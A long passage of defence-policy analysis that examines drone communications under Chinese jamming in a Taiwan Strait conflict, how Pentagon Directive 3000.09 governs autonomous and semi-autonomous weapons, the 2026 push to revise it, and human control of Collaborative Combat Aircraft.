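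Taiwan does not rely on Starlink. It distrusts SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, and the company has not met Taiwan's requirement that a local partner hold a majority stake. *Thwarting Communications Blackout*, a CNAS study (Stokes and Claffey, 2026), puts Taiwan's current and near-term satellite capacity at tens of gigabits per second at best. If 500 drones were in the air, as in the earlier example of 1,000 launches an hour, and each sent 2 megabits of video per second, they would need one gigabit per second in total. That would fit if ministries, hospitals and the rest of the armed forces left enough capacity free, but the drones would be crowded into a few patches of sea, as the Navy's were in California.

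Fifteen undersea cables connect Taiwan to the rest of the world and carry thousands of times more data than its satellites. They carry intelligence and orders between Taiwan and anyone helping it from abroad, but they can't reach a drone in flight.

A much thinner cable can connect an operator to a drone if the drone unspools it as it flies. Both armies in Ukraine already use wired attack drones like those proposed for Taiwan's beaches, with a hair-thin optical fibre as the wire. But the spool reduces the weight of explosives a drone can carry, the fibre can snag or snap, and many of these drones reach only 10 or 20 km.

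Radio mostly can't reach underwater vehicles, even in peacetime. Operators can use sound instead, but it takes ten seconds to travel 15 km and carries very little data. In the strait's shallow water, the noise of a whole fleet would also interfere with the signal. A vehicle can come up and raise an antenna to send one of the short reports that Pettyjohn and Campbell expect from underwater scouts. Such a report can warn a commander that the fleet is coming, but an operator can't use it to judge a target.

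### What China could do to the links

Jamming drowns out a signal at the receiver with a stronger one. A radio signal's strength falls with the square of distance, so a jammer close to the drone has an advantage over a distant operator. If the operator is 40 km from the drone and a ship with an equally powerful transmitter is 4 km from it, the ship's noise reaches the drone 100 times more strongly than the operator's orders.

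The drone sends its video to a receiver on the shore that is roughly as far from the ship as from the drone, so the ship's jammer has much less of an advantage against the video than against the operator's commands. An operator may therefore sometimes see a landing ship but be unable to send the drone commands.

Spoofing feeds a drone a convincing imitation of GPS signals so that it goes to the wrong place, perhaps outside the area that a commander approved. An operator watching the drone's video might notice, but a drone that is out of contact needs some other way to check its position.

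So far, China has not made large-scale electronic attacks on Taiwan, but Stokes and Claffey list cases from elsewhere. In March 2023 an Australian commercial aircraft over the Pacific had to fly without GPS because Chinese warships were jamming the signal. Chinese forces have also jammed the communications of Philippine ships supplying an outpost in the South China Sea. Stokes and Claffey expect a flood of such attacks in an all-out war and think drones could be particularly exposed.

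China could also attack the satellites themselves. The Pentagon's 2025 report on China's military lists jammers that target GPS and satellite communications, lasers that can blind or damage optical sensors, and missiles that can hit satellites in low orbit, according to SatNews (2025). A congressional report a month earlier warned that China's space weapons could "incapacitate" US communications, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

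China could also attack the ground equipment. Taiwan's satellite users depend on ground stations in Japan, Thailand and Guam. The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025) estimates that Chinese strikes could reach 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles (2,800 to 3,700 km) from China, far enough to hit Guam. A Taiwanese telecoms company plans to build a station in Taiwan, well within that range. Stokes and Claffey think that cutting all the undersea cables at once would be difficult but feasible, and that repairing them in wartime would be nearly impossible if China chose to prevent it.

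They also give reasons why China might hold back from physically attacking satellites. No country has ever physically attacked another country's satellites. Many of the satellites serving Taiwan belong to companies from third countries, and debris from an attack could hit China's own satellites. Jamming a satellite link is less drastic, because its effect ends when the jamming stops.

Jamming a network as large as Starlink is hard, though. Chinese researchers at Zhejiang University and the Beijing Institute of Technology concluded from a simulation that blocking Starlink over an area the size of Taiwan would take 1,000 to 2,000 drones with jammers, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Silencing Starlink over Taiwan would be a massive military challenge*. A terminal that loses one satellite can switch to another within seconds, according to Gizmodo. China would also have to keep replacing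 the jamming drones as they ran out of fuel, according to TechRadar.

But China would not need to cover all of Taiwan. A Royal Australian Air Force summary of the same study says that covering the island, which is about 36,000 square km, would take at least about 935 jammers, or one for every 39 square km. At that density, about 42 jammers could cover a 40 km by 40 km patch of sea around the landing fleet. This is a crude way to scale down a simulation, but it suggests that Starlink could work well in Taipei and badly near the ships.

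### What happened in Ukraine

In 2023 the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, partly because of Russian jamming. Most drones still need a continuous link to an operator and fall or drift off course when they lose it, according to CSIS in *Defining Autonomy*.

Terminal guidance, the onboard steering that completes an attack without the operator, made Ukrainian drones much more effective. CSIS's earlier study, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, found that drones able to navigate by themselves, including over the last stretch to the target, succeeded in about 70 to 80% of attacks, compared with 10 to 20% for those that could not. Crews needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures draw on interviews with Ukrainian officers and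 with companies that make the technology, and a drone could count as successful if it came down within a "reasonable radius". The real improvement may be smaller, but crews would still want the software even if the improvement were much smaller.

The software also changes when the pilot makes the final decision. Recognition software could once pick out a target at 300 metres, which a drone at 100 km/h covers in 11 seconds. The average range in combat has since risen to about 1 km, or 36 seconds of flight, and the range can reach 2 km in the best conditions. If the link fails after lock-on, the pilot can't call off the strike during the last half-minute or more.

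As of early 2025, people in Ukraine still made the decisions to attack, and drones with this kind of AI were rare. Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them in 2024, when it built nearly 2 million drones. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) described software for specific tasks, such as navigating without GPS and homing in on a target, as a step towards drones that run fully on AI.

Since late 2025 Ukraine has used drones with a range of 30 to 200 km against Russian supply convoys. The drones home in on targets semi-autonomously, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies. This is probably the most relevant Ukrainian evidence for the strait, which is about 170 km wide. However, trucks, unlike ships, keep to roads, and convoys have far weaker air defences than a fleet.

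If terminal guidance made attacks on ships three or four times as likely to succeed, the earlier example would require between 2,500 and 3,300 launches instead of 10,000. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, because a ship's guns and missiles could still shoot the drones down.

Ukrainian crews steered their drone boats by satellite. In September 2022, several boats heading for Sevastopol lost contact and washed ashore, according to Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, who had refused to extend Starlink's coverage to Crimea. Marine Link cites a Reuters report that Musk switched off Starlink for Ukrainian troops while they were trying to retake territory. Ukraine is now launching its own satellites, according to heise online's *US drones dependent on Starlink, Ukraine seeks its own path*.

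### How the strait differs

Ukraine's front line moves slowly, so each side has time to learn which frequencies the other jams and to change its radios. In the strait, the first crossing could be over before Taiwan's crews had worked out why their links were failing. China also has time to prepare. The Department of War says the PLA has rapidly tried to apply what it learned from Ukraine about autonomous machines and satellite communications. PLA writers are also studying Hellscape, the subject of Easton's *Crossing a Hellscape* (2026).

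Better links would also make the drones more expensive. The Diplomat's *The Drone Swarm Paradox in the Taiwan Strait* (2025) argues that drones would need jam-resistant, high-capacity satellite links and autonomous guidance to fight the Chinese navy, which would make them too expensive to use in huge numbers. This is a strong objection to putting a video link on every long-range drone, but a weaker one to using drones that need only simple guidance and a radio for short messages.

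Short distances would help Taiwan control drones near its own shore. Hanacek and Richards calculate in *The Arsenal of Autonomy* that it generally takes a petrol-engined drone weighing several hundred pounds to carry a 10-pound (4.5 kg) load across the strait. A light battery-powered drone launched from a hidden position on Taiwan could carry the same load to ships near the coast. It would need only a short radio link, or its operator could use a wire instead. An operator on Guam, about 2,700 km away, could use neither. Uncrewed jets that fly alongside a crewed fighter, which the US Air Force calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft, could partly avoid this problem because the person in charge would be flying nearby.

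### When the link goes dead

Designers have to decide in advance what a drone will do if it loses contact. The table compares five possibilities.

| Lost-link behaviour | Main drawback for the defender | Does it keep a human decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The drone may need GPS to get home, and the enemy may follow it to its crew | Yes, because it does not attack |
| Wait for contact | It uses up fuel and is easier to shoot | Yes, if it attacks only after an operator answers |
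| Self-destruct away from other vessels | The defender loses the drone | Yes, because it does not attack |
| Continue to an approved target | The target may have moved, or the reason for attacking it may have gone | Yes, as long as the drone finds the same target |
| Search for a new target | It may attack the wrong ship | Only the decision to approve the area |

Waiting makes sense when jamming comes and goes. A flying drone could circle outside the range of most of the fleet's guns for 15 minutes, then go home if no operator had answered. But jammers alone can defeat drones that wait or turn back, so commanders have a strong reason to choose one of the last two options.

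Continuing to an approved target is difficult at sea. After ten minutes, a ship moving at 15 knots could be anywhere in a circle of 67 square km, which may contain several other ships. The drone has to compare its sensor data with a stored description of the approved ship. If its software accepts any similar landing ship as a match, the drone is in practice searching for a new target. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 barred semi-autonomous weapons from choosing a new target when communications failed. Whether a weapon complied with that rule at sea could depend on how strictly its software defined "the same ship".

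### How "denied" is denied?

Some signals would probably get through for most of the battle, although the word "denied" suggests that none would. Iran's government had only mixed success jamming Starlink in early 2026, according to Stokes and Claffey. China would be far more capable, but it would have to avoid disrupting its own forces, which need radio to coordinate a landing. Stokes and Claffey suggest studying whether Taiwanese and American equipment could navigate by BeiDou, China's own satellite system, because the PLA would be reluctant to jam it.

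A jammer also gives away its position, because it has to transmit strongly enough to drown out other signals. For decades, militaries have had missiles that home in on radio transmitters. A Chinese captain who switches on a jammer may lose the jammer to one, or may have to keep turning it off to avoid attack. American forces would bring powerful jammers of their own, but most of the jammers would arrive on ships and aircraft that first had to push through Chinese forces.

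Short messages are much harder to jam than video. Video might need 2 million bits per second, while an order to attack or turn back could fit into 100 bits. If the operator's radio spends a whole second sending those 100 bits, each bit gets 20,000 times as much energy as a bit of video. In principle, that is more than enough to overcome the 100-to-1 disadvantage in the earlier example. But if the ship's jammer were 1,000 times as powerful as the operator's radio, it would block even the short message.

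Repeating the message also helps. If jamming lets through one message in ten at random, an operator who sends an order every second for a minute has a 99.8% chance of getting at least one through. With only ten seconds left before impact, the chance falls to 65%. An early order is therefore much more likely to arrive than a late one, although these odds are generous because real jamming can last for minutes without a gap.

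Operators may not always need video to approve an attack, either. At 10,000 bits per second, which is far too slow for useful video, a small still photograph of 160,000 bits takes 16 seconds to send. The landing ship moves only about 120 metres in that time. A photograph might be enough to recognise a large landing ship with its bow doors open, but it would help less with a dark hull at night.

### Which decisions could still get through?

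The table applies this to the four decision points and adds piloting because it demands the most from a link. The last two columns are estimates because no public test has measured how these links perform under Chinese jamming.

| What the person does | What has to get through | Last 5 km | 40 to 80 km out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves an area before launch | Nothing to the drone, but an order to the launch crew | Yes | Yes |
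| Chooses a ship | Short position updates, unless the drone can find the ship again | Likely | At times |
| Pilots the drone to its target | Continuous video and commands | Yes by wire; by radio, often only until lock-on | Unlikely |
| Approves an attack in flight | One clear picture and a short answer | Likely | At times |
| Calls off an attack | One short message | Yes by wire; likely by radio | At times, but less so in the last seconds |

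Only piloting needs continuous video. A commander who wants a person to approve each attack far out at sea could therefore use drones that send a photograph and wait for a one-word answer. Some answers would never arrive, and the drones waiting for them would be wasted. To avoid this loss, commanders would be tempted to approve an area instead of each attack.

Calling off an attack also depends on links other than the one to the attacking drone. If jamming or a cut cable blocks a ferry's distress call or another drone's picture, the operator may not know to call off the attack, even if the link to the attacking drone still works.

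## Must these weapons pass the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons?

An American drone that searches the strait for any Chinese landing ship and attacks without human approval must pass a review by top Pentagon officials before the military can field it. A drone that an operator sends to attack one particular ship needs no such review, even if it loses contact with the operator on the way. It is less clear whether a swarm sent to attack a group of ships needs review, because the rules don't limit how large or scattered the group may be.

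The rules are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Then-Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued the first version in November 2012. Hicks approved the current version in January 2023, seven months before she announced Replicator.

The directive binds only the US Defense Department. Taiwan's forces could fill a kill box with Taiwanese drones without any review in Washington, though buying American drones would require the usual approvals for arms transfers. The directive therefore applies to the American version of Hellscape but mostly not to Pettyjohn and Campbell's plan for Taiwan.

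### The directive does not require a human in the loop

Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

The word "appropriate" is deliberately loose. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls it "a flexible term", because the right amount of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even the functions of a single weapon. The primer adds that human judgment means people take part in deciding how, when, where and why the military will use the weapon, and doesn't require manual control. A commander who studies the shipping in a kill box before approving it could meet this requirement.

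Many people have misread the policy. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the 2012 version never used the phrase "human in the loop". The 2023 version doesn't use it either. Yet in June 2026 a Pentagon official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That may be how American forces operate today, but they could change the practice without breaking the directive.

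The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it at the time, referred to a "human operator". The 2023 definition drops the word "human", but software still cannot take the role because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

The directive does set some firm limits on a weapon that nobody is watching. The weapon must finish its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intent. If it can't, it must break off or get further instructions from an operator. A drone that has lost contact can't get instructions, so it would have to break off. An American drone in a kill box therefore needs a time limit, which would matter if the two sides agreed to a ceasefire while it was still searching.

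### Two approvals by three officials

The senior review has two stages. Before formal development of an autonomous weapon begins, three officials must approve it: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, from the same officials except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

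At the development stage, officials mainly review the design and plans, including how the weapon would choose targets, what risk it would pose to anything else, and how engineers would test it. They also check whether lawyers have done a preliminary review. By the fielding stage, tests must have shown how the weapon performs against an enemy trying to defeat it, and engineers must have shown that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Crews must also have adequate training and controls they can understand.

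Engineers can build and try early prototypes before the directive requires a review, because formal development begins only after a preliminary design review or, in the largest programmes, at a later milestone. "Fielding" excludes tests, exercises and experiments, so Paparo's forces could practise with autonomous drones that nobody had approved for war. The directive calls for both reviews when the Pentagon develops a weapon and then fields it, which implies that a finished drone bought from a company might need only the second.

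An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers them. This requirement could conflict with Hegseth's wish for manufacturers to change designs quickly. Reviewers could reduce the problem by approving a wide range of changes in advance, but they would then know less about the weapon that crews eventually launched. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need.

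Commanders in the field may not use or modify a semi-autonomous weapon so that it acts as an autonomous one without specific approval. If a drone had a setting that let it choose which ships to attack, Paparo would need that approval before ordering crews to switch it on when jamming began.

### What escapes the review

The directive does not cover several Hellscape systems. It exempts unarmed craft, including the scouts and the drones that relay messages. It also exempts mines and manually guided munitions, such as wire-guided ones, so it probably would not cover the wired attack drones proposed for the beaches.

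Underwater weapons are harder to classify. The directive exempts a mine that counts ships and explodes under the third, however little human judgment is involved. An underwater vehicle that waits on the seabed, counts ships and then swims to its target behaves partly like a mine and partly like a torpedo. The directive's glossary does not define a mine. Clark and Patt's phrase "mobile minefield" would not make a drone boat a mine, but a programme office might argue that a vehicle that moved only the last few hundred metres was one.

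Some weapons are subject to the directive but don't need the senior review. The directive plainly exempts semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode, which is the main exemption, although the Congressional Research Service's primer describes the review as applying to semi-autonomous systems as well.

Autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, provided they target equipment rather than people and an operator can stop them. A familiar example is the Phalanx, an automatic gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship. A similar exemption covers weapons that protect drones. The patrolling anti-aircraft missiles that Pettyjohn and Campbell propose might qualify if American forces used them to protect minelaying drones, but only if an operator could still call them off. Armed ground vehicles that autonomously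 fired at soldiers would not qualify, because they would be targeting people.

The last exemption is for autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. A drone that found an enemy radar and jammed it might qualify, but one that crashed into the radar would not.

### Five ways to attack a ship

The table applies the directive to weapons that American crews might launch at the fleet. The answers are interpretations of the directive's text, since the Pentagon has published no rulings on these cases.

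| What the weapon does | Category | Senior review? | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flies to a ship the operator chose | Semi-autonomous | No | Whether it has another mode in which it can choose ships |
| Loses contact and continues to that ship | Semi-autonomous | No | How sure the crew must be that it will find the same ship |
| Searches an area for any ship of a class | Autonomous | Yes, before development and before fielding | Very little |
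| Redistributes its drones among ships in a group the operator chose | Semi-autonomous | No | What counts as a group, and for how long |
| Redistributes its drones to ships outside that group | Autonomous | Yes, before development and before fielding | How anyone would know which ships were in the group |

Even a drone with a chosen target can need a review if it has more than one mode. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), Anduril's Altius drones, one of which was chosen for Replicator, can recognise and track targets and work in teams, and could plausibly count as autonomous by some measures. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator had to make the final decision to attack.

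That operating rule may or may not be enough to avoid the review. The exemption is for weapons without any mode in which the military *intends* them to act autonomously. If the Altius has no such mode, it is exempt, even if engineers could add one with a software change. If it has the mode and commanders only promise not to use it, it needs approval. The public can't tell which is true, and the distinction may depend on what a programme office wrote in its paperwork. The directive requires officials to document why a weapon is exempt before formal development and again before fielding.

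### What happened to the rule on lost contact

The 2012 rule that barred semi-autonomous weapons from choosing a new target when communications failed is missing from the 2023 directive.

The change matters less than it seems, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon has much the same effect as the 2012 ban. A drone programmed to pick a new ship when its link fails has an autonomous mode, so it needs the senior review. The Pentagon could also have approved such a drone as an autonomous weapon under the 2012 rules. But an engineer can find and follow a plain ban more easily than a rule that must be inferred from two definitions.

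The definition also covers some homing weapons. Some missiles switch on their sensors, or seekers, only near the end of the flight, and then lock on to a target. They count as semi-autonomous if their crews use tactics that "maximize the probability" that the seeker will detect only the selected targets. The directive sets no minimum probability.

This leaves a lot to the crew, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the fleet's ships are spaced 2 km apart, or one for every 4 square km of sea. Two minutes after a drone receives the position of a ship moving at 15 knots, the ship could be anywhere in an area of 2.7 square km, which probably contains no other ship. After ten minutes the area is 67 square km and holds about 17 ships, and after half an hour it is about 600 square km and holds about 150. Knowing the ship's course would narrow the search, and software might recognise the right hull.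 But if a crew launches from far away and then loses contact, the probability it is doing its best to "maximize" could still be very low.

The more natural reading of the directive is that tactics which usually find the wrong ship don't meet its definition of semi-autonomous. But the directive lets the officials who classify the weapon decide how reliable the tactics must be, so a weapon that picks a ship almost at random under those conditions might still count as semi-autonomous.

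### When is a group of ships a target?

A drone that searches for any ship of a given class is clearly autonomous under the directive. An operator may select a "specific target group", but the directive excludes a general class or a specific type of target from that term. If a drone is sent to attack any Type 075 assault ship in a set area, the drone selects the target rather than the operator.

Such weapons already exist. Israel has had the Harpy, a drone that hunts for radar transmissions and attacks their source, since the early 1990s, and a Just Security article describes it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The same article cites Ukrainian intelligence reports that in February 2025 Russia used the V2U, a drone that can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without an operator. A landing fleet would have many radars switched on, so a weapon like the Harpy would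 find many ships without needing to recognise them in images.

A swarm is harder to classify because the directive lets an operator select a group of targets, such as "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels". Suppose an operator selects 12 landing ships sailing together and sends 60 drones at them. Software assigns five drones to each ship, then reassigns ten of them after two ships sink. The swarm is still semi-autonomous because the operator chose all 12 ships, and the directive lets software prioritize selected targets and decide when to fire.

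A group of targets chosen by an operator may break up before the drones arrive. Just Security describes a swarm launched against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Doing so would arguably break the connection between the attack and the operator's decision.

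A landing ship at 15 knots moves more than 9 km in 20 minutes. In that time, two of the 12 may have turned back, and three ferries may have joined the rest. If the drones have stored a description of each original ship and can match it, they can leave the ferries alone. If they are programmed only to look for landing ships near a certain point, they are searching for a type of target, even if the operator selected specific ships at the start.

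An operator might also stretch the idea of a group in the other direction, by selecting the whole invasion fleet, hundreds of ships over thousands of square kilometres, as one "particular flotilla". The directive requires the group to be discrete, but sets no maximum number of ships, no maximum area and no time after which a sighting is too old. Under the broadest reading, much of what Pettyjohn and Campbell propose for open water would count as semi-autonomous if American forces did it, and the senior review would not apply. That reading seems to defeat the purpose of excluding general classes of targets, and a reviewer would have good reason to reject it. A Just Security article calls on the Pentagon to settle such cases by explaining how tightly bounded a group must be.

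### Would a review stop the weapons the plan needs?

The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, a Harvard study of Replicator's technology, law and policy, makes the strongest claim that the plan cannot work without autonomous weapons. It concludes that fully autonomous weapons "are necessary to support the U.S. military defense of Taiwan" because jamming would make human control impossible. It also argues that defences against drones are improving. Since late summer 2024, jamming and false GPS signals have made drones in Ukraine less effective, and China could do the same to American weapons that depend on their operators.

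The Belfer Center study defines autonomy differently from the Pentagon, calling a weapon fully autonomous if it can carry out its mission without human intervention once someone has activated it. If an operator picked a ship and a drone then flew to it without further contact, the drone could meet that definition, but it would be semi-autonomous under the directive. Jamming means that American drones must be able to work alone, but it does not by itself mean that they must be able to choose their targets.

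This objection is stronger for short-range drones. Close to a beach, an operator can pick a landing craft and software can finish the attack, as now happens with Ukrainian drones. By the time a drone launched from hundreds of kilometres away arrived, the operator's choice would be badly out of date, and the drone would often have to choose a ship itself or abandon the attack. The Belfer Center's conclusion is therefore much better supported for the long-range American drones than for drones in general.

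The Belfer Center study, whose chronology of Replicator ends in December 2024, puts fully autonomous weapons for Taiwan at least five years from operational use. But Clark and Patt think existing software can find slow troop transports in a small kill box. Part of the disagreement is about how sophisticated the weapon must be. The Belfer Center envisions drones that interpret a commander's intent and decide which new information to collect, all on a small computer with a limited battery. A drone boat that rams the largest ship in a kill box could be ready much sooner.

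A sophisticated weapon might also struggle to pass the review. The directive calls for technology that is "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". The Belfer Center argues that the deep-learning software such weapons need is too complex to explain its choices in words people can understand, and advises the Pentagon to put accuracy and traceability first. Since the directive calls only for an "appropriate" design, reviewers might accept a record of the drone's sensor data and actions in place of an explanation, but nobody outside the Pentagon knows whether they would.

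Testing is another obstacle. The directive requires realistic trials against an adaptive enemy, and the Belfer Center warns that the limited intelligence from Chinese exercises is not enough to train weapons for a large war. It suggests filling the gap with artificial scenes. One program generates them while another tries to tell them from real ones, and this can produce any number of scenes of landing ships in bad weather. But if the designers are wrong about China's decoys, training and testing on the same scenes could hide the mistake until the war began.

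A weapon out of contact with its operators would need to apply the rules of armed conflict by itself, so the Belfer Center's study recommends that military lawyers and targeting specialists help engineers build the Pentagon's interpretation of those rules into the software.

The Belfer Center considers a blockade of Taiwan more likely than an invasion. It thinks that in a blockade, senior American policymakers would fear escalation and limit autonomous systems to gathering intelligence or laying advanced smart mines, which the directive doesn't cover.

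### Has any weapon been through it?

In March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to go through the senior review. According to Breaking Defense, which received the statement, this left two possible explanations: either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for a review, or any that did had received a waiver. Human Rights Watch (2023) repeated the statement in a critique of the new version of the directive, which it thought was not radically different from the old one.

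Since then officials have disclosed less. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that in August 2023 a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy said the department had "started that process" under the new directive but that the details were classified. A month later a spokesperson declined to comment on any particular weapon. Horowitz, then head of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, also refused to discuss specific systems, but he explained that a new working group would advise programme offices on whether their weapons needed a review.

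A law passed in December 2024 requires the defense secretary to send Congress's defense committees a yearly report on autonomous weapons that the United States has approved or deployed. The first report was due by 31 December 2025, according to DefenseScoop (2024), and the requirement lasts until the end of 2029. The Pentagon may put details in a classified annex, so members of Congress could have a complete list that they are not allowed to discuss publicly.

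In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service noted that senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing such weapons or already had them. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the US military does not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons, and adds that no reports contradict this. The lack of contrary reports is useful but weak evidence, given the secrecy. The interpretation is doubtful because the directive describes how officials can approve such weapons, and its wording cannot show whether they have.

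### The argument over a new version

On 19 May 2026 Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican who chairs the Senate subcommittee on emerging threats, raised the directive with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief. She pointed to the huge budget request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and said the Pentagon was also combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions "at a pace that DoD Directive 3000.09 was not designed to ..." (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*, 2026).

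Ernst asked whether the department had formally reviewed the rules in light of this growth. Michael did not say that it had, but agreed that the directive "absolutely needs updating". He cited improving technology, the threat from adversaries, and lessons from the war with Iran. His examples were machines that hunt mines and space-based interceptors that would have to hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of launch. Neither involves choosing among ships with people aboard. Michael helps to apply the rules he wants updated, since he gives one of the three approvals that an autonomous weapon needs before formal development.

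The Pentagon approves weapons by type, so one approval can cover 10 drones or 10,000. A bigger budget therefore does not necessarily mean many more reviews. The number depends more on how many types the Pentagon buys and how often it changes their software. Ernst's point about AI targeting is harder to answer, because software that recommends targets to an officer is not a weapon under the directive, though CSIS has proposed treating the whole kill chain as a weapon.

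On 5 June, less than three weeks after the hearing, President Trump ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also requires a review every year after that. It does not specify which definitions or approvals to change.

The memorandum directs national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, which could mean a shorter review or more exemptions. But it also requires the AI they adopt to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor how a system operates and to "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can monitor or correct a drone over the strait while its communications are cut off. The Pentagon could argue that a time limit and a fixed area provide enough control, or could apply the requirement mainly to AI systems that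 stay connected. The new directive will have to reconcile rapid deployment with the requirement for control.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and a former Marine, worried that the Pentagon would rush. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) argued that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians in countries that host US forces. An enemy might even trick a hastily built weapon into causing such an incident so that the host country would close its bases to the Americans. Hellscape depends on access to places near Taiwan, so an American drone that hit a Japanese ferry during a crisis could help China more than the loss of many drones in battle.

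Gallego asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm, and whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons in their territory. He wanted answers by 26 June. About a week after sending the letter, he told NOTUS that he had not yet heard back.

Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, was less concerned. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons and that the directive was meant to adapt to new technology. But he thought Congress should pass a law making people central to decisions about force.

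Members of Congress have proposed several measures on autonomous weapons. Senator Mark Kelly's amendment to the Senate's annual defense bill would write the Pentagon's 2023 directive into law, so a later defense secretary could not unilaterally drop the review or the requirement for appropriate human judgment. The directive allows weapons that attack without a further human decision, so an article in the Small Wars Journal overstates the amendment's effect when it describes it as blocking the removal of people from the kill chain. A separate bill from Senator Adam Schiff, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would set design and safety requirements for these weapons.

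The House version of the defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Clark called that a "big change". The directive could then apply to software that draws up a list of ships for an officer to approve, which the current rules don't cover. Over the summer, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* said it was uncertain whether the new rules would pass the full Congress.

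Hegseth's deadline passed three months ago, and news coverage up to early December 2026 shows no sign of a published update. He may have missed the deadline or signed a revision without releasing it. By law, the defense secretary must notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons, so they could know about a new version before the public does.

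## Who decides when a Collaborative Combat Aircraft fires?

The US Air Force says a human operator decides when a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) fires. CCAs are uncrewed jets that fly and fight under the direction of a crewed aircraft. Once the operator has ordered an attack, software can carry out the launch by itself. It is less clear what would happen if the operator lost contact or was shot down during a fight.

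The U.S. Air Force's July 2026 press release, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, states that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator", who keeps command of the aircraft "at all times". Hicks's assurance about Replicator left open when the responsible person would decide. The Air Force's promise is much more specific because it ties that person's decision to the release of the weapon.

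### Few jets, and a pilot nearby

The first CCAs will mainly fight other aircraft, according to *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026). They will also carry sensors ahead of the crewed fighters. In a war over Taiwan, they would probably mostly fight Chinese aircraft, while other drones and missiles attacked Chinese ships.

Collaborative Combat Aircraft are expensive by drone standards. The price is classified, but an Air Force official put it at no more than about a third of an F-35's, or roughly $30 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. For $30 million, the Pentagon could buy 7,500 of the small attack drones in its Drone Dominance programme.

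A small number of these jets would require few firing decisions. One of the two designs now has a mounting point under each wing, so this example assumes that each jet carries two missiles. If 100 of them flew with 50 crewed fighters and fired everything, each pilot would have to approve an average of four shots during the whole flight. By comparison, the earlier example of drones attacking the fleet needed 1,000 launches an hour.

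The pilot may also be only tens of kilometres away, with a radar and some idea of where friendly aircraft are. If people can't keep control of these weapons, they are unlikely to keep control of cheaper ones.

### What the Air Force has ordered

In June 2026 the Air Force gave production contracts to General Atomics, which makes the FQ-42A Vengeance, and Anduril, which makes the FQ-44A Fury. Both companies had built prototypes, which have a Y in front of the name. By the end of July, Anduril's Ohio factory had finished its first Fury and General Atomics was starting to build its own jet, according to *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* (Ryan, 2026).

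The planned fleet has grown. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* gave a target of more than 150 jets by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. By September the service wanted at least 500 by 2032, according to Trevithick (2026) in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*. If it has 150 at the end of 2030, it will need 175 more a year to reach that target, which would cost about $5 billion a year at close to $30 million each. Army Recognition's *US Air Force to purchase 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2031* put the fiscal 2027 request for the whole programme at $1.431 billion, so the larger target depends on money not yet fully requested from Congress.

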